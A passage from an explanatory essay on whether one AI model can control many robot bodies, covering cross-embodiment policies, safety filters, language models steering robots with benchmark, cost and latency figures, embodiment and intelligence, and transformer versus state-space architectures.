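Random changes can easily describe an object that couldn't exist, such as a leg whose resistance to turning doesn't match any possible arrangement of its mass. For a real object, a matrix *J* that combines its mass, centre of mass and resistance to turning must be positive definite, which is roughly the matrix version of being a positive number. Such a matrix can always be written as

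*J* = *LL*ᵀ

where *L* is a triangular matrix and *L*ᵀ is its mirror image across the diagonal. The researchers varied *L* and then calculated *J*. The result is always physically possible, much as the square of any number except zero is positive. When they used a cruder method that treated body parts as boxes, the policy worked on only a few humanoids.

The researchers tested the finished policy in simulation on twelve humanoids it had never trained on. It kept all of them upright and scored about 85% as high as specialist policies, each trained for one robot. After they trained it further on each robot, it beat the specialists by about 10%. So even a company that wants a policy for only one humanoid may do best to start with a shared one.

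The policy also worked on seven real humanoids without further training, though two were versions of the Unitree G1. At a commanded walking speed of 0.6 metres a second, the robots' average speeds were off by 0.06 to 0.13 metres a second. All seven did worse than in simulation, and one full-size robot's error doubled. Some robots also opened a door and put a plush toy in a basket, but a person directed them by remote control, since the policy handles balance and coordination and doesn't decide what to do.

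Training on a variety of bodies seems to be an important part of this success. *H-Zero* (2025), which describes an earlier policy for humanoid legs, reports that training on more kinds of humanoid consistently improved results on unseen ones. That policy performed worse when it also had to control the waist and upper body, so controlling up to 32 joints is an advance.

### A million robot arms

In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to arms that pick things up and open drawers. They generated arms at random and rejected any that collided with themselves or couldn't reach a set of typical grasps. Only about one in 250 passed. Arms with eight joints passed about 40 times as often as arms with six. Better control wouldn't have helped the rejected arms pass, because the checks concerned only their geometry. This is a reason for caution about Son's forecast, since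 most of the bodies a superintelligence could control may not be worth building.

The final dataset has about 800,000 arms, rather than the million in the paper's title, and the researchers kept 18% of them out of training. OmniAct, a policy with 400 million parameters, receives the position of every joint and the direction in which it moves, measured relative to each camera, so it can directly relate an arm's elbow to a cup in the camera image.

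In 2,000 simulated trials with new arms in new rooms, OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time. A policy with the same training data but no description of the body scored 57.9%. OmniAct also beat a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, on the tasks both attempted. When the researchers trained OmniAct on half as many arms, its score fell to 56.5%, and with an eighth as many, to 36.2%. Fewer arms also meant fewer examples, so this experiment can't show which of the two lowered the score. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points to evidence from walking robots that adding bodies broadens a policy's abilities more than adding data from the same bodies.

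Fan and colleagues then tested two real arms, with 20 attempts each at moving an object to a container.

| Policy | Training on these arms | Successes on Franka | Successes on OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | None | 14 | 13 |
| Same simulated data, no description of the body | None | 11 | 0 |
| MolmoAct2 | A separate version for each arm | 14 | 7 |

The Franka is a common laboratory arm, fairly typical of the simulated ones. The OpenYAM is lighter and has a shorter reach than nearly all the simulated arms, and its gripper was new to every policy. The description of the body made a modest difference on the Franka and a decisive one on the OpenYAM. With only 20 attempts each, OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 on the OpenYAM could be partly luck, but a gap of 13 to 0 is very unlikely to be luck.

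OmniAct also picked up objects differently depending on the robot's body. When an object lay near the limit of a short arm's reach, the arm came in from the side, at about 20° to the table. The OpenYAM, which could reach that distance easily, picked the object up from above.

### Descriptions of behaviour that bodies can share

Two robot arms can pick up the same cup with different joint movements, but their hands may still follow much the same path. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this similarity to connect data from different robots in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*. They trained policies to predict the robot's own commands along with three things that would be nearly the same for both arms: the hand's path across the camera image, a box around the object, and a phrase such as "move left and down".

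The researchers trained policies on simulated data from three arms, then adapted them to two real arms of other types using 50 demonstrations of each task. The simulated data improved progress on the tasks by only 7% without the shared descriptions, and by 28% with them. The policy doesn't have to produce the descriptions while it works, because most of the benefit comes from learning to predict them in training. In simulation, the method worked less well for an arm whose gripper was missing from the earlier data.

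Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar success with two two-armed robots, the ALOHA and a Franka. Each could do tasks for which only the other had training data. The ALOHA already had a large dataset, and adding data from other robots helped it less than adding a method that aligned the robots' movements. As with Open X-Embodiment, data from other robots helps most when a robot has little of its own.

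### Inferring the body from recent motion

A description of a robot's body can become wrong when a motor wears out or the robot picks up a heavy load. A policy can instead observe how the body responds to commands. If arm A turns its elbow by 6°, its hand moves about 5 cm. The same turn moves arm B's hand about 6 cm when its wrist is straight, because the hand is farther from the elbow. A policy could use a few such movements to identify which arm it has. RAPTOR, the small drone policy, identifies the aircraft it is flying in this way.

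In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) built a version for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. One network estimates the range of each joint and the load on the body from the last 0.4 seconds of movement, and the walking policy uses those estimates. The researchers ran ten real-world trials in each of four conditions, with and without the adaptation.

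| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 |
| One front leg limited to 30% of its usual range | 2 | 8 |
| One front leg limited to 10% of its usual range | 0 | 3 |

When one leg was restricted, the robot detected the problem within half a second and used the leg as a crutch. The Go2 weighs 15.7 kg, so a 5 kg load is nearly a third of its weight. But all the trials used one model of robot and two kinds of change, so they are evidence that a policy can cope with an altered body, but they didn't test whether it can identify an entirely new one.

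### When pooling data hurts

Pooled data can do harm even when it all comes from one robot. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, used a real WidowX arm with six types of controller, the low-level software that turns a policy's commands into motor forces. With a soft controller, the arm gives way when it meets resistance, so a person using the arm to plug in a USB stick can press the stick against the port and feel for the opening. With a stiff controller, the same movement jams the plug, so the person lines it up carefully first.

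A policy trained on all the data together tends to average these incompatible strategies. One such policy succeeded in only 17.5% of trials with controller types it hadn't trained on. When Yang and colleagues also gave their policy recordings of commands and the movements that followed, it succeeded in 50.3%. In another test, a policy succeeded in 12% of trials with only the controller's name and settings, and in 50% with recordings from a different task. An accurate description of the controller can therefore be insufficient, because the policy also has to learn what a skilled operator would do with that arm.

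Yang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why earlier projects mostly escaped this problem. Each robot in Open X-Embodiment was usually in its own laboratory, so a policy could use the background to predict how the robot would respond. That clue disappears when the same type of robot runs different software in thousands of homes.

Pooling data across robots can also favour the most common kind of body. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), a policy trained on many walking robots did worse on average than policies trained on one robot each. Several four-legged robots improved a lot, but two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1, did much worse, and the dataset had relatively few robots like them. The drop in performance appeared only when much of the data came from poor performances, and it disappeared with expert data. This is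 a risk for a company that plans to collect data on whatever its robots happen to do.

*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) reports that examples chosen to correspond across robots helped more than simply adding varied data, especially when the robots had different grippers.

### Safe movement depends on the body

A policy that works well on average across robots can still be dangerous on a particular one. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) argues that robots can share much of their safety reasoning, such as noticing an obstacle and deciding to avoid it. But the same hand movement can be safe for one body and unsafe for another, because the rest of the arm moves differently.

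Suppose both arms in the example have to put their hands 50 cm forward and 50 cm up, and a table lies 5 cm below the shoulder. Arm A can do this with its first link level, above the table. If arm B points its last link straight up, its joints must turn to about −12°, 86° and 16°, which puts its elbow 8.5 cm below the shoulder, so the elbow hits the table. Arm B could instead use 16°, 86° and −102°, which keeps the elbow 11 cm above the shoulder. But a policy that commands only the hand's position can't choose between these two sets of angles.

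CrossSafe is a filter that checks each movement before the robot makes it. Let *h*(*s*) be the gap between the robot and the obstacle in situation *s*, with a negative value if they overlap. The filter estimates *V*(*s*), the smallest gap that will ever occur if the robot moves as safely as it can from then on:

*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), max *V*(*s*′)}

Here *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the movements the robot could make. A collision is unavoidable in any situation where *V* is negative. When the filter predicts that a proposed movement would lead to one, it substitutes a safer movement, specified joint by joint.

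Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on five two-armed robots, using a planner that ignored a drink carton in the robots' path. Without the filter, the robots hit the carton in 64.1% of trials. The filter cut this to 39.8% on robots it had trained on and 49.8% on robots it hadn't, but on one unseen robot, the Piper, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. Filters trained on only one robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on unseen robots, so training on more than four bodies would probably help further.

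These results support both halves of the argument. Some of the skill carries over to new bodies, but not enough to make them safe. A robot that hits obstacles half the time is too dangerous to use near people. Scoring 85% as well as a specialist may be good enough for walking across a laboratory, but before relying on a robot to avoid people, a company would need evidence from that particular robot.

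### How far one policy can go

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that robots' data and control systems differ too much to directly compare how well policies handle new bodies. The broad pattern across these projects is still fairly clear.

For basic skills, one policy can already come close to controlling any robot within one family of bodies. This works best for walking humanoids, where a shared policy controlled real robots it had never trained on, and starting from that policy worked better than training from scratch. It works less well for single arms, where OmniAct still fails in more than a third of simulated trials, and for six-rotor drones, where the shared policy crashed more often than specialist policies did. In each case, the new bodies were variations on a body plan that the training had covered thoroughly.

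The claim is mostly unproven across families of robots. CrossFormer can run arms, wheeled robots and four-legged robots with one network, but it needed data from each of these families and gained little from combining them. Its quadcopter is the only machine in these tests from a family missing from the training data, and CrossFormer steered it as if it were a wheeled robot. A policy trained on arms and humanoids would have no obvious way to run a robot with a hundred legs.

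Training one control model across many robot bodies weakens the case for humanoid lock-in but doesn't remove it. A company with a new humanoid can start from a shared model, so the first humanoid to sell in large numbers won't necessarily keep its lead over other humanoids. But data from humanoids helps much less with machines of a very different shape, so humanoids as a group could still gain an advantage over those machines. The result will probably be many variations on a few well-studied body plans.

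Simulation could help the stranger bodies catch up. The humanoid policy and OmniAct learned entirely from simulated robots and then controlled real ones, so a new family of robots doesn't need a large fleet to supply its first training data. It does need an accurate simulator, which can be hard to build, as the brick robots showed. A superintelligence that could build better simulators could probably train a policy for a hundred-legged robot before anyone had built the robot. It could then train a separate policy for each body, so it might have little need for a single policy that fits them all.

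## Language models in data centres that control robots

CrossFormer, OmniAct and the other shared policies learned to control robots from robot data, real or simulated. Since September 2026, people have also used general-purpose language models to control robots. These models learned mostly from text, code and pictures, yet the best of them now beat models built for robots on several tests. The language models run in data centres and send commands to the robots over the internet.

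Language models matter for Son's forecast because they don't need a new output layer for each kind of body. A model can read a description of the commands a machine accepts, then issue those commands or write a program that does. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) collects demonstrations from the first month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. People used Astra to slice cucumbers, to drive a car in a parking lot, and, after five attempts, to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

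### From planning to movement

In April 2022, Google researchers used a language model to choose a robot's actions in an early system called SayCan. The model could work out that a robot facing a spill should fetch a rag and then go to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag. For each of the robot's skills, the language model estimated how useful the skill would be as the next step, and another network estimated how likely the robot was to manage it from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and chose the skill with the highest product. Other software had to turn an instruction such as "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved to be the harder problem.

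In 2023, Google's RT-2 also produced the robot's movements. Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the gripper's position and rotation as numbers. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, and Construction Physics describes the approach as still very common. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

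Language models without this extra training remained bad at running robots. *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* (Jacobs) describes Butter-Bench, a 2025 test in which leading models had to fetch butter in an office using a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot accepted simple commands, such as driving to a given point, so the models didn't have to control its motors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still completed only 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. Another model turned the robot on the spot several times without making progress.

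Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra can specify exactly where a robot's gripper should go, whereas earlier general models could only give broad instructions for another model to carry out.

### From a camera image to a movement

Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block in a bowl. The software varies, but the process usually goes something like this:

1. The language model receives the instruction, a list of the commands the robot accepts, and a picture from its camera.
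2. It finds the block in the picture and estimates where the block is in the room.
3. It sends a new position for the gripper, or writes a short program that moves the gripper above the block, lowers it and closes it.
4. Software near the robot calculates the joint angles and drives the motors.
5. The model gets a new picture, checks whether the gripper is holding the block, and tries something else if it isn't.

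The second step is harder than it sounds because a picture is flat. If the block appears *u* pixels to the right of the picture's centre and is a distance *Z* in front of the camera, its real distance to the right is

*x* = *Zu* / *f*

where *f* is a fixed property of the camera, also in pixels. With *f* = 600, a block 200 pixels to the right and 60 cm away is really 20 cm to the right. If the model misjudges the distance as 70 cm, it sends the gripper about 3 cm too far to the right and 10 cm too deep. A gripper that opens 8 cm has only 2 cm to spare on each side of a 4 cm block, so it misses.

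Tools that measure depth can make up for a weaker model. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes software that gives a language model distances, fixed reference points and possible grips on request. With these tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, succeeded in 77.8% of trials on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, with only ordinary camera images, succeeded in 61.1%.

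The third step leaves a lot of choice about how much the language model does itself. In its robot tests, Anthropic let its models set the force of each motor directly, write the code for a controller, train a controller by trial and error, or give broad directions to an already trained policy.

### Scores in simulation and on real arms

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. On 23 November 2026, language models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in first. The index works like a chess rating. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its odds of getting the better score on the same benchmark are

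odds = 10^(*d*/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points above π0, the best robot model of October 2024, so its odds of beating π0 are about 100 to 1. A model that always did slightly better than π0 would have even higher odds, so this doesn't mean Astra is 100 times as good at handling objects. π0 also isn't hard to beat now. Its best success rate in three groups of tests on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from Nvidia, was 6.4%.

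Playground also reports a figure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

Playground also calculates that the leader's odds of beating π0 have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before. That trend depends heavily on two releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days. It would be unwise to extrapolate it very far.

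The comparison also leaves out some of the strongest robot models. The newsletter Understanding Robots points out that almost no outsiders have tested the best models from the leading American robotics companies. Generalist, Dyna and Skild have published impressive videos, but the public leaderboards mostly contain models that anyone can download. So language models have overtaken the robot models that outsiders can test, but those may not be the best ones.

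Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives the full results of AA-Robotics-Sim, the test mentioned earlier in which nine language models steered a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and was then tested in ten new ones with different rooms and lighting. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice. Each attempt scored 100 if it succeeded and earned partial credit if the task was partly finished. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average of 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 46.1.

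GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, or walking in the warehouse. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, which included chess, watering plants and loading a dishwasher, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

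According to Laurente-Ticong, a separate controller kept the robot balanced, so even the perfect walking score needs some qualification. The models had more trouble with the robot's hands. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers round it. In an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions warned that it was fragile.

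Scores in simulation can mislead, as the brick robots showed. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, therefore tests models on real robots, according to its profile from the startup investor Y Combinator. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports results from Robocurve's trials with two robot arms. GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for Claude Fable 5.1, a gap too large to be due to chance. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

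Real-world tests tend to be small because somebody usually has to put everything back after each attempt, and robots overheat or break. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half for 160 trials of Astra and Fable 5.1, even with six robots.

### How tasks and software change the scores

A model's place in a ranking can depend on which tasks the designers included. RoboDojo, a benchmark by researchers at several universities, has 42 simulated tasks. Some need precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. Others need simple movements and some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Understanding Robots found that GPT-6 Astra did very well on the knowledge tasks and poorly on the precise ones, while the best robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly had the highest average, but a couple more precision tasks might have put another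 model first.

Replacing a single knowledge task with a precision task can change which model scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model succeeds at 90% of knowledge tasks and 20% of precision tasks, while a robot model succeeds at 40% and 60%. If 19 of the 42 tasks test knowledge and the rest test precision, the language model wins by 51.7% to 51.0%. If 18 test knowledge, the robot model wins by 51.4% to 50.0%. RoboDojo now lists systems like Astra separately from dedicated robot models.

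Language models have since become better at precise work. Playground reports no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading model's odds over the next three months.

The software between the model and the robot can matter as much as the tasks. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, first with its original control software and then with new tools. The new tools let the model change how fast the arms moved and send several commands without waiting for another answer from the data centre. The last row comes from Laurente-Ticong's results for ten attempts with each version.

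| Measure | Original software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time per attempt | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |
| Model cost per success | $328.68 | $12.72 |

The cost per success fell by a factor of about 26 with the same model. Ten attempts are too few to make the perfect score reliable, but the savings in time and money are hard to explain by luck. The savings also make it hard to judge how well a language model can control robots, because a low score may come mostly from badly designed software that somebody could fix in a week.

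### Delay, cost and connections

Nvidia tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab without training it on any robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 66.3% in a simpler version of the test where it controlled the robot more directly. The best dedicated model on the public leaderboard had scored 51.0%, though in a different round of testing. Two dedicated models that Nvidia tested itself, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5, scored 36.8% and 28.0%.

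The dedicated models took milliseconds to choose a movement, while Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per call in the simpler version. A cup that slides off a table 75 cm high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a robot that waits for Astra cannot catch it.

Balance is just as urgent. Treat a standing robot as a weight at height *L* above its ankles. If it starts with a small lean *θ*₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after *t* seconds is roughly

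*θ* = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*L*))

where cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially and *g* is the strength of gravity. For a robot about the height of the G1, *L* might be 0.7 metres. A lean of 1° then becomes 30° in about 1.1 seconds. This is why AA-Robotics-Sim needed a separate balance controller, and why any two-legged robot under a slow remote model will need something similar.

Nearly all of the delay comes from the model's computation, so a faster model would greatly reduce it. Cutting it from 18.56 seconds to 0.1 seconds would take between seven and eight halvings, which seems possible given how fast these models are improving. Until then, a robot can carry out one movement while the model computes the next, or the model can send several commands at once.

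Cost is also a serious limit. Playground estimates that on the hardest tasks for RoboDojo's real robots, the top language model finishes about one attempt in ten, and each completed task costs about $115 and takes 30 minutes. If these figures include the failed attempts, one attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. At the same speed and cost per attempt, a model that succeeded nine times in ten would then cost about $13 and take a little over three minutes per completed task. Playground projects about $12 and three minutes a year from now if the pace of improvement since September continues. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of its attempts.

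In Nvidia's test, the coding session cost $36.40 per success and the simpler version $1.96. If those averages include failures, 100 attempts would have cost about $2,720 with the coding session and $130 without it. The coding session produced eight or nine more successes, so each extra success would have cost roughly $300, and few warehouse tasks are worth that much.

Much of that money went on text that the model had already processed earlier in the session and had to use again. The coding session used 30.9 million tokens per success, at an average of about $1.18 per million. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so nearly all the tokens must have been the cheap, reused ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces a 60% cut in the price of reused tokens, to $0.40 per million, and a 20% cut in the price of others. At the new prices, the same session would cost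 about $17.

A dedicated model small enough to run on the robot costs little beyond the chip and the electricity. In Robocurve's improved bottle test, the language model alone cost roughly $190 an hour. Most employers pay a person far less than that, and a person would stand the bottles up in a few seconds.

A remote model also needs a connection to the robot, which underwater robots mostly lack. A factory can provide a reliable connection, but a robot that loses its signal on a staircase must be able to stop safely or carry on by itself.

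### One large model, or a large one and a small one

Researchers disagree about whether frontier language models will take over robot control completely. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could well do both the reasoning and the movements. OpenAI seems to agree. In November, unwire.hk reported that the company had dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. OpenAI said they had expected to build robot control on video models such as Sora, then found that general models like Astra could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interprets the change as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem.

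OpenAI had other reasons to reorganise. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company to drop side projects. It says it is still committed to robots and is developing a humanoid, which Altman hopes to show publicly in 2027.

Playground's data somewhat supports the idea of a single model. Among 21 language models, those better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). This makes sense because the models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher at controlling robots than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by nine. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, improved a great deal at coding but gained only 70 points on the robot index.

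Playground suggests that some companies have started to train their language models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this. If so, skill at controlling robots doesn't come automatically with general intelligence. But such training would make it easier for one model to do everything, because a company could add robot control to its main model just as it added coding.

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything. He told Williams that it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, which would probably need a small local model in case the connection failed. Shi also expects robots to need small, specialised models on board. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the company Walden Robotics, says that robotics companies have an advantage because their machines are gaining experience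 in real factories. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the machines do produce data that a laboratory working mainly with text doesn't have.

HomeBody, a robot from researchers at Stanford and Caltech, already splits control between a language model, GPT-6 Astra, and a gaming laptop. According to Berliner Zeitung, the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, then threw away spoiled milk and fetched a person's tablets from a drawer. Astra chose among five skills, such as gripping or opening a drawer, and decided where to use them. The laptop calculated the arm movements without a specially trained robot policy. If the hand missed, the robot tried another grip by itself and requested a new plan from Astra only when that failed. It still stood motionless between actions while it waited for Astra, and parts of the video run at 14 times normal speed.

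The large model can also do most of its work before the robot starts. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* describes a system in which a language model writes and improves the control code before the task and makes no corrections during it. The system succeeded 70.0% of the time. An earlier system, CaP-Agent0, scored 68.29% but could call its language model up to 66 times per attempt. Its score fell to 24% without the repeated calls. At Astra's speed in Nvidia's test, 66 calls would take more than 20 minutes.

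Some skills are hard to write as code, so language models have begun to train other models to perform them. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which eight stations each have a two-armed robot and its own coding agent. With a little human help, the agents set up automatic ways to reset the scene and recognise success. They then read research papers, changed the training code, tested the results on the robots and shared what worked. The resulting policies succeeded up to 99% of the time at tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and cutting a cable tie. The time to master the block task fell from about five hours with one agent to two with eight.

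A large remote model working with small local ones seems the more likely arrangement for some years. A network as small as RAPTOR can balance a drone, so using even a much faster Astra to keep a machine upright would waste computation. But the small models may not remain a separate business. If a general model can write or train them in an afternoon, it will have taken over robot control, even though the small models still move the robots.

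Either arrangement should make unusual bodies easier to use, because a language model could both choose the body's actions and help train its movements. These tests have mostly used ordinary robot arms and one popular humanoid, and none has used a very strange body.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some philosophers and engineers have argued that a machine can't become very intelligent without a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on bodily skills that nobody can write down as rules. Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity, made a related argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He pointed out that evolution took much longer to produce animals that could move around and react to their surroundings than it did to add language and expert reasoning. He concluded that reasoning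 must be fairly simple once an animal can move and react, so AI researchers should start with simple robots and work up.

Language models learned to reason before they could handle objects well. OpenAI reports record scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on tests of legal and scientific work, but the same model, which can do sums on an abacus, can't load a washing machine. Its reasoning can't depend on manual skills it doesn't have, so Brooks seems to have been wrong that machines would have to acquire such skills first, though he was right that moving and reacting are hard.

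A superintelligence, as defined here, must excel at cognitive work but doesn't need to be able to do physical tasks. It could therefore exist in a data centre before any robot can reliably do laundry.

A good reply is that language models learn from people who have bodies. When a model predicts that a full bucket will be heavy, it is using the experience of people who have carried one and written about it. So these models are evidence that an intelligent machine doesn't need its own body, but not that intelligence could have developed if nothing had a body.

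Second-hand experience may also lack something that comes from acting on the world. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens that saw almost the same things. In each pair, one kitten walked round a small carousel, pulling the other in a basket. The walking kittens learned to judge depth normally, but the passengers didn't avoid an apparent drop until they had spent some time moving freely.

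Astra is a partial counterexample. Williams connects its skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also let it make a detailed 3D computer model of a car's gearbox. A neural network can evidently learn a lot about space from pictures and software. But OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it trained the model, and if Playground's suspicion is right, some of the later improvement came from practice with robots or simulations of them.

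The strongest evidence that a language model needs some contact with the physical world comes from ENPIRE. All three coding agents it compared could solve the block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed with real robots, where friction and the movement of objects were harder to predict. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty wherever its data and simulators were wrong, and it would have to run experiments to find out. It could run them on borrowed robots, as the agents in ENPIRE did, so it would need access to bodies but not a body of its own.

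## The transformer's hold on AI model design

CrossFormer and RT-2 control very different robots, but both are transformers. The leading language models that now steer robots are probably all transformers too. A transformer is a neural network that relies on attention, an operation in which each part of an input draws information from the other parts, weighted by relevance. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, less than four months after Son's speech. They wanted to improve machine translation.

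The transformer may have succeeded because any thorough search for a good design leads to it, in which case a superintelligence might use it too. Or it may have succeeded because the industry built its chips and software around an early winner and never gave rival designs a fair test.

### Attention in a three-word sentence

For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information the token needs, the key describes what information it has, and the value is the information itself. The formula for attention is

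Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and *d* is the length of each key. *QK*ᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key. Softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Take the sentence "Anna hurt herself", with invented keys of four numbers each. If the query for "herself" is (1, 1, 1, 1), the calculation goes like this:

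| Word | Key | Score | Score divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| hurt | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| herself | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24% |

The model computes each score by multiplying the matching entries of the query and the key and adding up the products. To get the weights, softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

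Suppose each value has two entries, one for "Anna" and one for "injury". If the values are (10, 0) for "Anna", (0, 10) for "hurt" and (2, 0) for "herself", their weighted average is (7.1, 0.9). The network's new description of "herself" is therefore mostly about Anna. In a real model, training determines the numbers, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

A transformer layer makes several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, then passes each token through a small, ordinary neural network. Leading models stack dozens of these layers.

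Attention needs nine scores for three words and *n*² scores for *n* tokens. As Raschka explains in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, this *n*-by-*n* table is why the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the number of scores from a million to a trillion in every head of every layer. Most language models compare each token only with itself and earlier ones, which saves about half of the work but doesn't change how fast it grows.

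The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of language model designs, lists 256 kilobytes per token for IBM's Granite 4.1, which has 30 billion parameters and full attention in all 64 layers. At the model's maximum input of 131,072 tokens, the stored keys and values take up about 34 gigabytes, more than half the size of its parameters at 16 bits each.

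### From text to images and robots

Attention works on anything that engineers can cut into pieces and turn into lists of numbers. Images were difficult at first because they have so many pixels. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that a small picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a sequence of 65,536 inputs, which would need more than four billion scores. In 2020, Google researchers cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a token. The same picture then has 256 tokens and needs only 65,536 scores.

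The Vision Transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks, then the usual design for images, when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Convolutional networks have a built-in tendency to detect small local patterns, which helps when examples are scarce. A transformer has to learn which parts of an image to use, and with enough data, what it learns works better than that built-in tendency.

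The same scheme works for robots. A vision-language-action model can treat pieces of the camera image, the words of the instruction and the robot's joint readings as tokens in one sequence.

The smallest controllers are an exception. RAPTOR, the policy that flies almost any quadrotor, is a recurrent network, an older design that updates a small memory at every step. The network that steered the Delft racing drone was even simpler. Keeping a drone level depends on what happened in the last fraction of a second, so searching through a long history would add computation for very little benefit. So even now, no single architecture runs all the machines on Son's list.

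### Rivals with a fixed memory

State-space models avoid the growing table by keeping a memory of fixed size. At each step *t*, the model combines the old memory *h* with the new input *x*, then calculates an output *y*:

*h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *Ch*ₜ

Training sets *A*, *B* and *C*. The work per token stays the same however long the input is, but the memory has to lose some information. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with *A* = ½ and *B* = 1. The inputs 8, 0, 4 set it to 8, then 4, then 6. The inputs 0, 8, 2 set it to 0, then 8, then 6. Both sequences leave the memory at 6, so the model can't distinguish them afterwards.

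Real state-space models store far more than one number. S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues published in 2021, made them practical for long inputs. Mamba improved them in 2023 by letting each input affect what the memory keeps and drops.

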